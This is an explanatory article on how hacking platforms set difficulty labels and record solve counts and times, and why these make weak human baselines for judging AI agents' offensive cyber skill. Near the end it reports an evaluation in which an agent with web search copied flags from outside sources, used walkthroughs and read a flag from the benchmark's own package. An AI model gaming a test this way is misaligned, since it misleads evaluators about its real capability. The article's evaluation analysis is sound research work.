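# Hacking-platform difficulty ratings and player statistics as human baselines for AI agents

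## What hacking platforms record about difficulty and about players

A hacking platform is a website that hosts deliberately vulnerable computer systems for people to practise breaking into legally. Hack The Box, a commercial platform, advertises five million members, 1,720 practice labs and 19 million hours of play. Students use these sites to learn, security staff to keep up their skills, and recruiters to find people to hire. Researchers and AI companies use the sites' published difficulty ratings and player statistics as a human baseline, to judge how well an AI agent hacks compared with people. An agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps, sometimes with a person's help and sometimes alone.

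Most of the tasks are machines or challenges. A machine is a complete vulnerable computer that the player must take over, usually in several steps. A challenge is a smaller, self-contained puzzle on one subject, such as cryptography. To prove success in either, the player finds a flag, a secret string hidden inside the task, and pastes it into the website. A machine on Hack The Box normally holds two flags, and the site records a "user own" for the flag that proves ordinary access and a "system own" for the flag that proves full control. Hack The Box sorts its machines into official tiers of Easy, Medium, Hard and Insane, and adds a Very Easy tier for challenges.

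In a capture the flag competition, or CTF, teams have some hours or days to solve tasks like these. They submit flags for points, and a leaderboard ranks them. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) among the usual subjects. In another common format, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised CTF in 1996. Hundreds now take place every year, some for schoolchildren and some for the world's best specialists.

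### One machine, from release to a year later

Suppose a platform that uses Hack The Box's rules releases a machine called Larder on a Saturday evening and labels it Medium. Larder and its figures are invented.

| Time since release | System owns | Average player vote, out of 10 | Help in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | no votes | none |
| 48 minutes | 1 | 4.0 | none |
| 1 day | 260 | 5.8 | hints on the forum |
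| 20 weeks (retirement) | 2,400 | 5.5 | hints on the forum |
| 1 year | 4,100 | 4.9 | full walkthroughs |

The people who build or vet a machine predict its difficulty and label it before any player attempts it. The label does not have to be updated to reflect how players later perform.

The first-solve time, here 48 minutes, runs from a machine's release to the first correct system flag. Players call the first solve "first blood". Hack The Box gives extra points for it and shows the winner's name on the machine's page, so fast players have good reason to be ready when a machine comes out. The time describes one person or one team on one evening, and it depends on the platform's rules. Players with free accounts used to attack shared copies of a machine, where one player's reset erased everyone else's progress. According to Hack The Box's *A global community of hackers battle it out for a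 top spot* (2026), every player now gets a private copy.

The solve count and the player difficulty vote take longer to build up, and they never fully stabilize. In *How to Play Machines*, a guide for Hack The Box newcomers, Gordon says that players rate a machine's difficulty after submitting a flag. The vote on Larder therefore leaves out anyone who gave up without finding a flag, and those people presumably found it hardest. Gordon also refers beginners to the forum thread linked from each machine, where players discuss the steps they are stuck on, so even an early solver may have had a hint.

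Hack The Box keeps about 20 machines active, adding one and retiring one each week, so a machine stays active for about 20 weeks on average. Machines don't retire strictly in order of age. In *Machine Retirement*, an older thread on the site's forum, a player observes that one of the four oldest machines nearly always goes, but that Rope2 stayed for about six months. A retired machine earns no points, and its walkthroughs (step-by-step solutions, some official and some by players) become public. Most retired machines are open only to paying subscribers. The site still counts new system owns after a machine retires. Of Larder's 4,100 system owns after a year, 1,700 came after retirement, from people who could have followed a walkthrough, and a researcher who copies the total from the page cannot tell which of them did.

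A solve rate is a solve count divided by the number of people in a group, so it depends on which group is chosen. Suppose 9,000 members started Larder before it retired, and 2,400 of them had finished it by then. The solve rate could correctly be given as 27 per cent of those who started or 0.05 per cent of a membership of five million.

### Elapsed time and active time

The times on these sites are almost always elapsed times, which include sleep, meals and work on other puzzles. Active time counts only the time a person spends working on the task. The gap between the two can be very large. A University of Zaragoza training site stamps each solve with its place in the order of solves and the time since release. One entrant's page shows five answers submitted within 85 minutes on 4 November 2025, and four of them are stamped "4 years, 11 months after release".

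Contest solve times have a milder form of the same problem. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve in its 2026 contest for business security teams came 13.8 hours after the event opened. A team may have spent far less time than that on the puzzle itself, because the recorded time includes work on the puzzles it opened earlier.

Solve times are more useful when the clock starts as the player first opens the task. Petrov and Volkov explain that Hack The Box estimates challenge difficulty this way, using the median participant's time from downloading the files or starting the task's server to submitting the flag. That time still includes nights. First-solve times probably include the fewest idle hours, since the winner usually begins at release and keeps going, but a team can split the work, so one short time may reflect several people's effort.

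Measuring active time requires watching people work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recorded ten professionals as they searched a university's network for weaknesses, and counted them as active if they had typed within a three-minute window, so someone who read code for ten minutes would count as idle. Active time did not correlate with success. The recordings suggest that it varied so much because some participants started an automated scan and came back later for the results, while others searched manually in the meantime.

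### Five ways to place an agent among humans

Evaluators use these records to make claims about an agent in five main ways. For each, a reader needs to know which humans the agent is compared with, how many people they were drawn from, what help they had, and how time was measured.

The crudest way to compare an agent with human hackers is by the highest difficulty tier it has solved. If an agent takes over a machine rated Insane, for example, its makers may call it an Insane-level hacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses its own scale, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". A comparison by platform label reflects human performance only if players' results helped set the label. The highest tier solved also doesn't show how many attempts the agent made or how long it took. If the machine had already been retired, the agent's training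 data may have included a walkthrough.

A competition rank at least compares an agent with real opponents. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, entered Claude in seven contests during 2025. In PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams, inside the top 3 per cent. Only 6,533 of those teams solved anything, and among them the same place is inside the top 5 per cent. A month later Claude solved nothing in the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, so its standing depended far more on the opponents than on which teams were counted. Rank also depends on when it is measured. At an invitation-only Airbnb contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, Claude was fourth after an hour, with 13 solves, but solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. The amount of human help varied as well. During PicoCTF a researcher sometimes relayed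 the puzzles by hand through a chat window, and Claude made its slowest progress then. It did far better with direct access to a standard set of hacking tools.

Those results all come from 2025 models. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

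Comparing an AI's solve rate with the human solve rate shows what share of the tasks each completed, regardless of the order of finish. The result also depends on who is in the human group. By Hack The Box's figures, teams that worked with AI in a 2025 contest had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams across all active teams, and 1.69 times within the top 5 per cent. Human solve rates from 2026 may also include tasks solved with AI help. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) drew on six years of competition records from Carnegie Mellon University, covering hundreds of thousands of people. They found a pattern that held steady for four years, began to shift in 2025 and broke in 2026, when the median time to a first hard solve was five minutes. They link the change to AI tools.

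The ratio of agent time to human time, which makes the best headline, depends on which humans were timed. An agent that takes ten minutes on a task is six times faster than a human who takes an hour, but another human might be much quicker. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed two groups of people on the same four software repairs. The maintainers of the code were 5 to 18 times faster than hired contractors, who often did not know the project's tools. Four repairs is a small sample, and hacking could differ from programming. Still, an agent could be several times faster than one group of competent people and several times slower than the other. The ratio also leaves out every task the agent failed, unless the evaluator assigns a time to failures.

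The last measure is the time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software work, and others have applied it to hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and put the horizon of two leading models of the time at roughly three hours.

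Any distortion in human completion times carries over to the time horizons calculated from them. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, relied mainly on first-solve times to estimate how long CTF tasks take. A reader objected that these are the fastest times in a group and a poor guide to how long a typical expert takes. Peters agreed and added that this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. If a typical expert needs an hour for a task but the fastest team in the contest needed ten minutes, an agent that solves it gets credit for a ten-minute task.

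A hypothetical contest shows how the choice of measure can change whether an agent looks better or worse than humans. Of the 200 teams that register for its ten challenges, 120 solve at least one, and together they submit 600 correct flags. An agent solves four challenges, which is above the average of three for all registered teams but below the average of five for teams that solved at least one. Suppose also that the agent typically takes 40 minutes to solve a challenge, while the average human solve arrives ten hours after the contest opens. By that measure the agent is 15 times faster. But if the humans spent only 30 minutes of those ten hours working on the challenge, the agent took a third longer than they did.

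### Why evaluators use the crowd's records anyway

Some evaluators do recruit people and time them, but the cost explains why more do not. Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work from each, a total of $20,000 before researchers' pay. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. That time would cost about $150,000 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional penetration tester (someone hired to break into a client's systems). Such studies are also slow. The research institute RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from September 2025 to January 2026 to observe 157 participants, and it studied lower-skilled attackers, who are easier to find than experts.

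Even AISI, a government institute, lacks human timings for most of the tasks in its main hacking suite. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

Hacking platforms already have records on thousands of people, and these are usually free to read. Cyber Apocalypse 2025, a Hack The Box contest that Petrov and Volkov used, drew 18,369 registered players in 8,129 teams, more people than a paid study could realistically recruit. They ran AI tracks at that contest and one other for $7,500 in prizes. They also argue that policymakers can interpret a result against human teams more easily than a benchmark score. Anthropic adds that a live contest uses new puzzles, so the model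 cannot have seen the answers in training.

Lin and colleagues argue that CTF puzzles often lack the realism of a working network, and that contests between agents and people miss the main risk, which is that one operator can run many fast agents at once. This is a fair criticism of what the tasks measure, but their own study had only ten participants. Paying them also did not establish how long they worked. The top scorer had done a good deal of scouting from outside the network before receiving the machine on which the official work began. The researchers knew this and published it, whereas a platform would have recorded only a username, a flag and a timestamp.

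## How Hack The Box and VulnHub set difficulty labels and collect player votes

In Hack The Box's early days, *How to submit a challenge to HackTheBox*, a forum post by Stylish, told challenge creators to email their files with a solution and, if they liked, their own opinion of the difficulty. The company set firmer criteria for machines in May 2021, when it changed its submission process and offered to pay for submissions. *New Machine Submission Process* (b3rt0ll0, 2021), a post on the company's blog, described each difficulty tier by its number of steps, the kind of attack and the false trails a creator could include.

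An Easy machine typically takes two or three steps. The player can run a published exploit (ready-made attack code for a known flaw) unchanged and needs only the most basic scripting. Authors can't include binary exploitation (attacking a compiled program, usually through the way it handles memory).

A Medium machine also takes about three steps, so it differs from an Easy one mainly in the kind of work. The player has to devise a straightforward attack for that particular machine and write simple scripts. The route should be clear from the context or from hints, with no "rabbit holes", the players' term for false trails.

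A Hard machine takes three to five steps, involves complex concepts and requires the player to chain different vulnerabilities. It can require more searching, but b3rt0ll0 warns authors against pointless false trails. An Insane machine usually takes five or more steps, though three very hard steps are enough. It may use any kind of attack and may include false trails that have a purpose.

A machine with three steps could therefore belong to any of the four tiers, depending on someone's judgement of what is straightforward, complex or really hard. The criteria describe only the machine and include no target for how many players should solve it or how long they should take.

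Machines still come in the same four tiers, but it isn't clear whether authors still work from the 2021 criteria. Fischer's *Machine Submission Process* gives the company's current instructions, which don't include step counts or prices. Authors must offer a coherent path and make the difficulty come from the complexity of the attack, without unreasonable guessing. Fischer doesn't repeat or withdraw the older criteria.

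### Payment and staff review

Hack The Box paid authors more for harder machines. In 2021 it offered up to $300 for an Easy machine, $600 for a Medium one, $850 for a Hard one and $1,100 for an Insane one, including a bonus for quality. The largest proportional jump was from Easy to Medium, where the guaranteed payment doubled from $250 to $500. An author whose machine was between Easy and Medium therefore had a reason to add a step that made it harder, or to argue for a Medium label that might overstate its difficulty.

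The sums were small, though. In a guide for authors that lists slightly lower rates, Hack The Box reported that its top earner had made around $4,000 from seven machines, or about $570 each. Authors also had reason to prefer some tiers because of the release queue. The site rotates its weekly releases through the tiers, and at the time it had so many Medium Linux machines waiting that a good Hard Windows machine was likely to come out much sooner.

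Staff review limits how far an author can misstate a machine's difficulty. A Release Committee reads the author's solution and looks for new techniques and realism. The content team then checks that the machine works as described and is fun to play, and many machines go back to their authors several times. This probably catches obvious inflation, such as an author labeling a two-step machine with a ready-made exploit as Hard. It is less suited to borderline cases, because the reviewers are experienced professionals who have the solution in front of them, and people who know the answer to a puzzle tend to underestimate how long it takes to find. The guide doesn't mention testing machines with players of different abilities before release.

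The quality bonus doesn't correct difficulty labels either, because a player can enjoy a challenge and still think it belongs a tier lower. Under Hack The Box's *New Challenge Submission Process* (2021), a challenge's author earned the bonus if the challenge received at least ten votes and more than 90 per cent of its ratings were positive.

### What other platforms grade

VulnHub, a site that offers vulnerable machines for download, grades them by type of vulnerability. Its *Defining Difficulty* has five tiers, and each includes everything in the tiers below it. Very Easy covers password guessing, published exploits that work unmodified, and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web page's input. Easy adds cracking stored passwords and attacking the core of the operating system. On a Medium machine, the player may have to modify an exploit and link a few vulnerabilities.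 Hard adds encryption, systems with extra defences, and long chains of vulnerabilities with no public exploit. Very Hard adds only "The Unknown".

VulnHub also warns that difficulty may change over time, as people write tools that make the work easier, discover new techniques or find routes the author never intended. This matters for comparisons that use old machines, because a machine correctly labelled Hard on release keeps that label even if a later tool makes it much easier for both agents and people.

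Hack The Box sets the difficulty tiers for its investigation tasks, called Sherlocks, by how long they should take. In a Sherlock, the player works out what an attacker did from the evidence left behind. According to Diablo's *Sherlocks Submission Requirements*, a Very Easy Sherlock should take no more than an hour, an Easy one two to four hours, a Medium one four to eight hours, a Hard one two days and an Insane one five days. Authors again earn more for harder work, from up to $125 for Very Easy to $1,250 for Insane.

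The hours in these labels are expectations, not measurements, which makes them less useful to researchers who want to compare agents with people. Diablo adds that the time depends heavily on experience for every tier except Insane. The unit also changes from hours to days partway up the scale. Two days could mean 16 hours of work or 48 hours on the calendar, so a researcher who used the calendar reading to estimate human task length would get a figure three times as large.

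TryHackMe, another training platform, grades its tasks, called rooms, by how much help they contain. In TryHackMe's *Creating a room*, an Easy room gives full guidance, a Medium room gives some, and a Hard room gives none, so the player proceeds by trial and error. Room authors who are unsure pick the tier they feel fits best, and testers suggest another if they disagree. According to Blackout's *The Room Review Process*, staff test the rooms first, and community volunteers then try some of them. The volunteers are probably closer to ordinary players than staff are, though they are likely to be keener than average.

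picoCTF, the school contest that Claude entered in 2025, expresses difficulty in points. picoCTF's *Problem Developer Guidance* recommends values towards 100 and 200 for problems that mainly teach and towards 400 and 500 for more novel ones. Authors can adjust the difficulty after they have a working prototype.

CTFd, a company whose software runs many competitions, uses six levels, from 0 to 5, based on what a player needs to know. Its *CTF Challenge Levels* lists textbook SQL injection at both level 3 and level 4, although VulnHub counts SQL injection as Very Easy.

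### One machine under six schemes

An invented machine called Cellar illustrates how far the labels can diverge. The player gains ordinary access through a textbook SQL injection, then takes full control with a published exploit that needs no changes. Cellar has no hints or false trails, and an experienced tester finishes it in 90 minutes.

| Scheme | Basis of the label | Cellar's label |
|---|---|---|
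| Hack The Box machines, 2021 | Steps, kind of attack, false trails | Easy |
| VulnHub | Type and number of vulnerabilities | Easy |
| Hack The Box investigations | Expected time | Easy |
| TryHackMe | Amount of guidance | Hard |
| picoCTF | Teaching or novelty | 100 to 200 points |
| CTFd | Knowledge needed | Level 3 or 4, out of 5 |

The investigation tiers fit a machine only loosely, but 90 minutes is over the limit for Very Easy. TryHackMe's Hard rating comes entirely from the lack of hints. If Cellar appeared on both TryHackMe and Hack The Box, a company could truthfully say its agent solved a Hard task, and a rival could dismiss the same result as Easy.

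A small change to the machine can also change its difficulty label. Cellar would move up to Medium under both Hack The Box's and VulnHub's criteria if the player had to edit the published exploit to make it run.

### Who votes, and when

Player votes could correct an author's mistakes about difficulty, but on Hack The Box the voters are people who solved the challenge. *Source code for hackthebox.challenge*, from the unofficial programming tool PyHackTheBox, shows that the program sends the flag and a difficulty score in one message. The score runs from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. The official difficulty and the average player score are separate fields, which suggests that high votes don't automatically move a challenge from Easy to Medium.

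Leaving out the people who gave up lowers the average difficulty vote and can also hide differences between machines. Suppose 1,000 people start each of two machines. On one, 800 finish and give it an average vote of 5 out of 10. On the other, only 50 experts finish, and they also vote 5 because the work was moderately hard for them. The site shows the same vote for both machines. The average vote can even fall as machines get harder, if only people who find such machines easy finish and vote.

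The rating scale's starting position may also affect scores. One player guesses that it starts at 5 out of 10 and that anyone who submits a flag in a hurry therefore records a 5. PyHackTheBox's code doesn't show whether this is right, because a program that uses it must supply a score every time. If the guess is right and a fifth of voters leave the scale alone, a machine that the other voters rate 3 on average will show 3.4 and one they rate 8 will show 7.4, which narrows the gap from five points to four.

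Even without a default, a middling difficulty vote can hide wide disagreement among players. One machine was rated 5 out of 10 but was worth only 20 points, which newcomers could take as a sign that it was easy. Many players had voted it easy, but another spent nearly two days on the first part and advised beginners against it. Some of the disagreement may reflect which players already knew the technique. First-solve times also contradict the difficulty labels of some machines.

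OffSec, a company that trains penetration testers, has replaced its authors' labels with votes. According to OffSec's *Rating Feedback and Community Rating FAQ*, learners rate a lab's difficulty from one to five stars, and the average, rounded to the nearest star, determines the label. One star means Fundamental, two mean Intermediate, three or four mean Advanced, and five mean Insane. Learners can vote soon after starting a machine, so the average can include people who later give up. But a first impression counts as much as a rating from someone who finished, and learners can't revise their scores after submitting the whole form.

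The rounding also makes Advanced a broad label, covering averages from 2.5 to just under 4.5, or half the range between one star and five. A lab whose average drifts from 2.4 to 2.6 moves from Intermediate to Advanced even if the lab itself hasn't changed. Anyone who reports that an agent solved an Advanced lab on OffSec should give the date and the lab's average rating.

### Easy for whom?

Hack The Box often receives reviews from beginners who found its Easy content very hard. In *When "Easy" isn't easy*, 0xdf (2024), who designs training labs for the company, replied that "easy" has meaning only relative to a baseline. A task that is easy for an experienced penetration tester may be very difficult for a university student new to security, and a task that is easy for the student will challenge a child learning to type. 0xdf compares an Easy machine to an easy marathon, which may have few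 hills but which most people still couldn't run.

In the essay, 0xdf describes Hack The Box's weekly releases as a competition for many of the best hackers in the world, and directs beginners to 28 Very Easy machines that come with walkthroughs. "Easy" therefore seems to mean easy for someone who has already trained. 0xdf doesn't specify how much training, or what share of trained people should succeed. Without that information, the tiers can't be matched to a level of human skill, but they still rank the machines by difficulty, which can help a researcher compare two agents on the same platform.

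### Agents graded by tier

*PentestGPT* (2023) was an early attempt to grade language models this way. The researchers chose 13 machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub (seven easy, four medium and two hard) and divided the work into 182 sub-tasks. GPT-4 took over four easy machines and one medium one, Google's Bard took over two easy machines, and GPT-3.5 took over one.

GPT-4 completed 71 per cent of the sub-tasks on the easy machines and 42 per cent on the medium ones, so the tiers predicted where the model would do worse. The easy machines averaged 11 sub-tasks each, the medium ones almost 18 and the hard ones 17. Since the hard machines had about as many sub-tasks as the medium ones, their difficulty seems to have come from what each step involved, but there were only two of them. The machines also come from two sites with different criteria, so an easy machine from VulnHub may not match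 an easy one from Hack The Box.

The researchers then built a tool, also called PentestGPT, that suggested next steps to a human operator. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the tool completed four of ten selected active machines on Hack The Box for $131.50 in model fees and ranked in the top 1 per cent of more than 670,000 community members.

That ranking exaggerates the achievement of taking over four machines. Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* also gives a formula for a member's title, based on the share of active machines and challenges the member has completed. Under the current rules, with 20 active machines, a member who had fully taken over four of them and solved no challenges would have completed less than 20 per cent and would hold the title Script Kiddie, the second lowest of seven. The top 1 per cent is probably so easy to reach because a large share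 of members have few points or none.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a successor, PentestGPT v2, using Claude Opus 4.1. The agent competed in Hack The Box's Season 8, a ranked competition held from May to August 2025 on 13 newly released machines across all four tiers. It took over all four Easy machines, all four Medium ones and two of the three Hard ones, but neither of the two Insane ones. It finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

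The results match the order of the difficulty labels, but each tier contains very few machines. An agent that could solve only half of all Medium machines would still solve all four in the test about one time in 16. An agent that could solve 30 per cent of Insane machines would fail on both about half the time.

PentestGPT v2, using newer models, compromised 12 of the original 13 machines, compared with GPT-4's five in 2023. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that public walkthroughs for these retired machines may have inflated the score. They also label difficulty inconsistently. In one passage they count Joker and Falafel as the set's two Hard machines, but in another they also describe PlayerTwo as Hard. The agent solved Joker and Falafel and failed only on PlayerTwo, so its record on Hard machines is either two out of two or two out of three.

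The agent failed to solve PlayerTwo because the machine used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. After three failed attempts, it dropped the approach, as its designers had programmed it to do. Deng and colleagues distinguish between difficult tasks, which an agent can solve by searching better, and novel ones, which require invention. Hack The Box's tiers don't separate the two, so two Hard machines can pose very different problems for an agent.

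The number of steps, at least, seems to matter for agents. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five earlier systems. On tasks that typically took one to three steps, better tools resolved 68 per cent of the failures. On attacks that took five to ten steps across several computers, 79 per cent persisted regardless of the tools. The agents forgot passwords they had found or committed too early to a bad route. The longer tasks also differed in other ways, but the finding gives some support to Hack The Box's practice of counting steps.

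Results are much harder to interpret when they aren't broken down by difficulty tier. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, failed to fully take over any of ten Hack The Box machines. The testers had told them what types of vulnerability were present and which intermediate steps to complete, and the models completed 41 to 54 per cent of those steps on average. Because the score pools all ten machines, it is unclear whether the models failed on Easy machines or Insane ones. Llama 4 Maverick dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

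Hack The Box now runs its own tests of AI agents. *Benchmarking AI security* (b3rt0ll0, 2025) introduced AI Range, a service that adds new targets every week and logs every action an agent takes. These logs could show things a difficulty tier doesn't, such as how efficiently the agent worked. In one evaluation, Hack The Box tested several leading models on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web application security risks. b3rt0ll0 gives no success rates by difficulty tier, and the leaderboard compares AI agents only with one another, not with the site's human players.

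### What "solves Medium machines" establishes

Deng and colleagues infer from the perfect scores on Easy and Medium machines that PentestGPT v2 may be ready for "typical enterprise targets", but the season's results don't support that. As they point out earlier in the paper, puzzle designers make sure a solution exists, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness. Real networks also have defenders, who can mislead an agent with false clues. Deng and colleagues themselves treat benchmark results as measures of specific technical skills rather than of real-world effectiveness.

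The Medium result is still an achievement, because the agent had to get from no access to full control on machines too new for it to have memorised a published walkthrough. If the 2021 criteria still applied, each attack took about three steps, at least one of which needed custom work, unless the agent found an easier route that the machine's author had missed.

The result doesn't show that the agent is a "mid-level hacker", because the label doesn't record how many people with a given amount of experience can take over a Medium machine, or how long they need. Hack The Box's median solve times for challenges are closer to that kind of evidence because they at least measure human performance. The agent's reliability is also uncertain after only four successes. A Medium label from TryHackMe would reflect the hints in the task more than the attack.

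OffSec's difficulty labels for humans may soon be a poor guide to how hard a lab is for an AI agent. Its *User Generated Content FAQ* requires outside authors to make almost all new labs "AI-resistant", which means the labs should force automated solvers into longer sessions and higher costs without changing the intended difficulty for human learners. If they succeed, an agent may fail a new Intermediate lab after solving an older Advanced one, even though people rated both labs accurately.

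## Solve counts for Brainfuck, a retired machine with published walkthroughs

Solve counts are much harder to interpret once solutions are public, though they should be a better guide to difficulty than an author's label because they record what players did. Solutions are public for Brainfuck, one of Hack The Box's early machines. Its page, *Brainfuck*, gives a release date of 29 April 2017, an Insane label, 6,780 user owns (ordinary access) and 6,521 system owns (full control). The number of system owns is therefore about 96 per cent of the number of user owns.

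That ratio is surprising for the site's top tier, where one might expect many players to get stuck halfway. The synopsis describes a machine with many steps, none of them too difficult, so people patient enough to reach the first flag may usually reach the second. Many players may also have followed a walkthrough, and someone copying a complete solution has little reason to stop in the middle.

The totals of 6,780 players who reached the first flag and 6,521 who took over the machine (system owns) fit either of two explanations. All 6,780 may have worked unaided, with 96 per cent of them finishing. Or only 518 may have reached the first flag on their own, and half of those gave up there, while the other 6,262 players followed a walkthrough to the end. In the second case, only 259 people took over the machine independently. Neither total includes anyone who gave up before the first flag.

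### Help while a machine is active and after it retires

Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans players from sharing solutions, flags or hints for active content, but lets them publish walkthroughs and videos once the content retires. The ban on hints is hard to reconcile with the forum thread that the site links from each machine. Players also help each other in private messages. One player complains in the forum thread *Integrity of Hack The Box* that some people ask so many questions that they are practically given the flag, while others question several people and piece the answer together. The site credits these players with the same own as someone who asked nobody.

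Complete solutions have also circulated before retirement. The security company NVISO (2020) published an employee's advice on reaching first place in Belgium, which pointed readers to an online collection that included walkthroughs for active machines. Each file opened only with the machine's final flag, so in principle only people who had finished the machine could read it. But at the time each machine's flag was the same for every player, so anyone who got it from a friend could open the file.

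Once a machine is retired, players can find help without asking a friend. The site offers walkthroughs, and IppSec, a well-known YouTuber, publishes video solutions. Almost all Easy and Medium retired machines also have Guided Mode, a series of questions that leads the player along the intended route. Brainfuck has walkthroughs but probably not Guided Mode, because it is rated Insane.

### Why the count keeps growing

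Solve counts are cumulative, which gives older machines an advantage over newer ones. The counts also depend on who can play a machine. Most retired machines require a subscription, but Gordon explains that free members can play a short list of recently retired ones. A machine on that list is therefore open to every member just after its walkthroughs come out.

Popularity can raise a machine's solve count without any change in difficulty. In *On the quality of recent boxes*, a player called delo includes Brainfuck in a list of recommended machines, but suggests that people practicing for OffSec's penetration testing exam might skip it. Recommendations like these send players to particular old machines, and most of those players will have access to a walkthrough.

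Dividing the solve count by the whole membership makes any success look rare. Brainfuck's system owns equal only 0.13 per cent of Hack The Box's five million advertised members, most of whom probably never tried the machine. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* makes this mistake easy by mentioning the site's 670,000 active users in its note on how many users had completed each target.

A count taken over a fixed period soon after release would be more useful. In its ranked Seasons, Hack The Box counts only solves from a machine's first week, before official walkthroughs appear, and gives every machine the same time. Players may still have had hints, and those who compete in a Season are probably more motivated than most, but the count doesn't include years of solves by people following published solutions.

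### How often players copy answers

In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues measured answer sharing directly at picoCTF in 2014. They made 100 versions of each of ten problems, with different flags, and randomly assigned them to 3,185 teams. A team that submitted the flag for another version had very likely got it from someone else. Of 127,412 submissions, 1,081 (0.84 per cent) were copied flags, and 460 teams (14 per cent) submitted at least one.

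The 0.84 per cent figure understates the copying, because most of the submissions were wrong answers. Not counting repeated attempts, teams tried a copied flag on a problem 530 times, compared with 16,604 genuine solves. In an ordinary contest, where every team has the same flag, all 530 would have counted as solves. But in 68 per cent of these cases the team later solved the problem itself, so copying would have inflated the final total by only about 1 per cent.

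The effect would have been much larger on Repeated XOR, a harder cryptography problem that only 182 teams solved. There were 56 cases of copying, and 47 of them involved a flag that leaked when a student asked for help on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. Three quarters of the 56 never led to a genuine solve, so with a single shared flag the solve count would have been 224, or 23 per cent too high. A leak matters more when few people can solve the task honestly, but this isn't a firm rule, since the hardest of the ten problems had 35 solves and no detected copying.

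Copying also depended on how easily a flag could spread. A problem whose flag was the title of a Disney song had 165 cases, while one with a very long random flag had three. Burket and colleagues traced about three quarters of all cases to a source, usually another team at the same school. Some of the traced cases were innocent, because students had changed teams and reused flags they had found themselves.

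These rates don't transfer directly to Hack The Box. Burket and colleagues suspect that sharing was more widespread at picoCTF than elsewhere because most players were novices, many played in classrooms, and the contest lasted 12 days. But a Hack The Box machine stays active for about 20 weeks, which leaves more time for leaks. Once a machine retires, walkthroughs are allowed, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how many people use them.

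### What rotating flags leave undetected

Hack The Box began varying its machines' flags in March 2020. According to a player in *Official Academy Discussion*, a flag should change after every reset and differ between servers, so one copied from a friend will usually fail. The scoring system sometimes fails to register the new flag, so players who solved the machine get an error and the count may miss some genuine solves. Hack The Box has since added unique flags for each team to challenges on its competition platform. However, a player in *Randomize flags per challenge instance* reports that the flags on the beginners' Starting Point machines stayed the same.

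Rotation makes it harder to copy a flag but doesn't stop people from copying the method. The picoCTF study had the same limitation, since a team that learned the method from someone else and applied it to its own version looked like any other solver. In *So how do we protect write ups now?*, a player says people on flag-sharing forums responded to the 2020 change by sharing whole walkthroughs. Another points out that a player could give someone else their connection file to have that person take over the machine for them.

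Hack The Box monitors its platform for cheating and has a person review suspicious activity. That may catch someone who finishes an Insane-rated machine in five minutes, but a player who reads a walkthrough on another website and takes a plausible amount of time leaves little evidence.

### When the agent has the walkthrough

An agent may have learned a machine's solution in training or may find it by searching the web during the test. Some developers train on solutions deliberately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a training set of 6,188 contest walkthroughs covering 4,610 problems from 2017 to 2025. Hack The Box now forbids using its content, including walkthroughs, to train or test AI without permission, but the ban doesn't remove what existing models have already learned. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the benchmark CHECKMATE excluded Hack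 The Box because so many of its solutions are public.

In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, the testers took the simpler precaution of asking each model whether it knew the machine. The answers are weak evidence, because a model that doesn't recognise the name might still recall the solution when it meets the same software and flaws.

Comparing old tasks with new ones is a better test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran two agents, each with three models, on 180 problems from contests between 2017 and 2023 and on the problems from five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 14.4 per cent of the old problems and 6.3 per cent of the new ones. A standard rating of the contests suggests that the two sets were about equally difficult, but Lee and colleagues call the rating coarse and say they can't separate the effect of leaked solutions from that of difficulty. The best model was GPT-4.1,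 which is weak by current standards, so the gap may be different now.

When Lee and colleagues gave one of the agents web search, its success rate on the old problems rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 and used a walkthrough in eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from there. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since human players also search for techniques.

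They then told the agent, without the added search tool, not to use any prior knowledge of the task, and its success rate fell from 13.6 to 9.7 per cent. They attribute most of the drop to the agent no longer using solutions it remembered. But the instruction also told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning, which could have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

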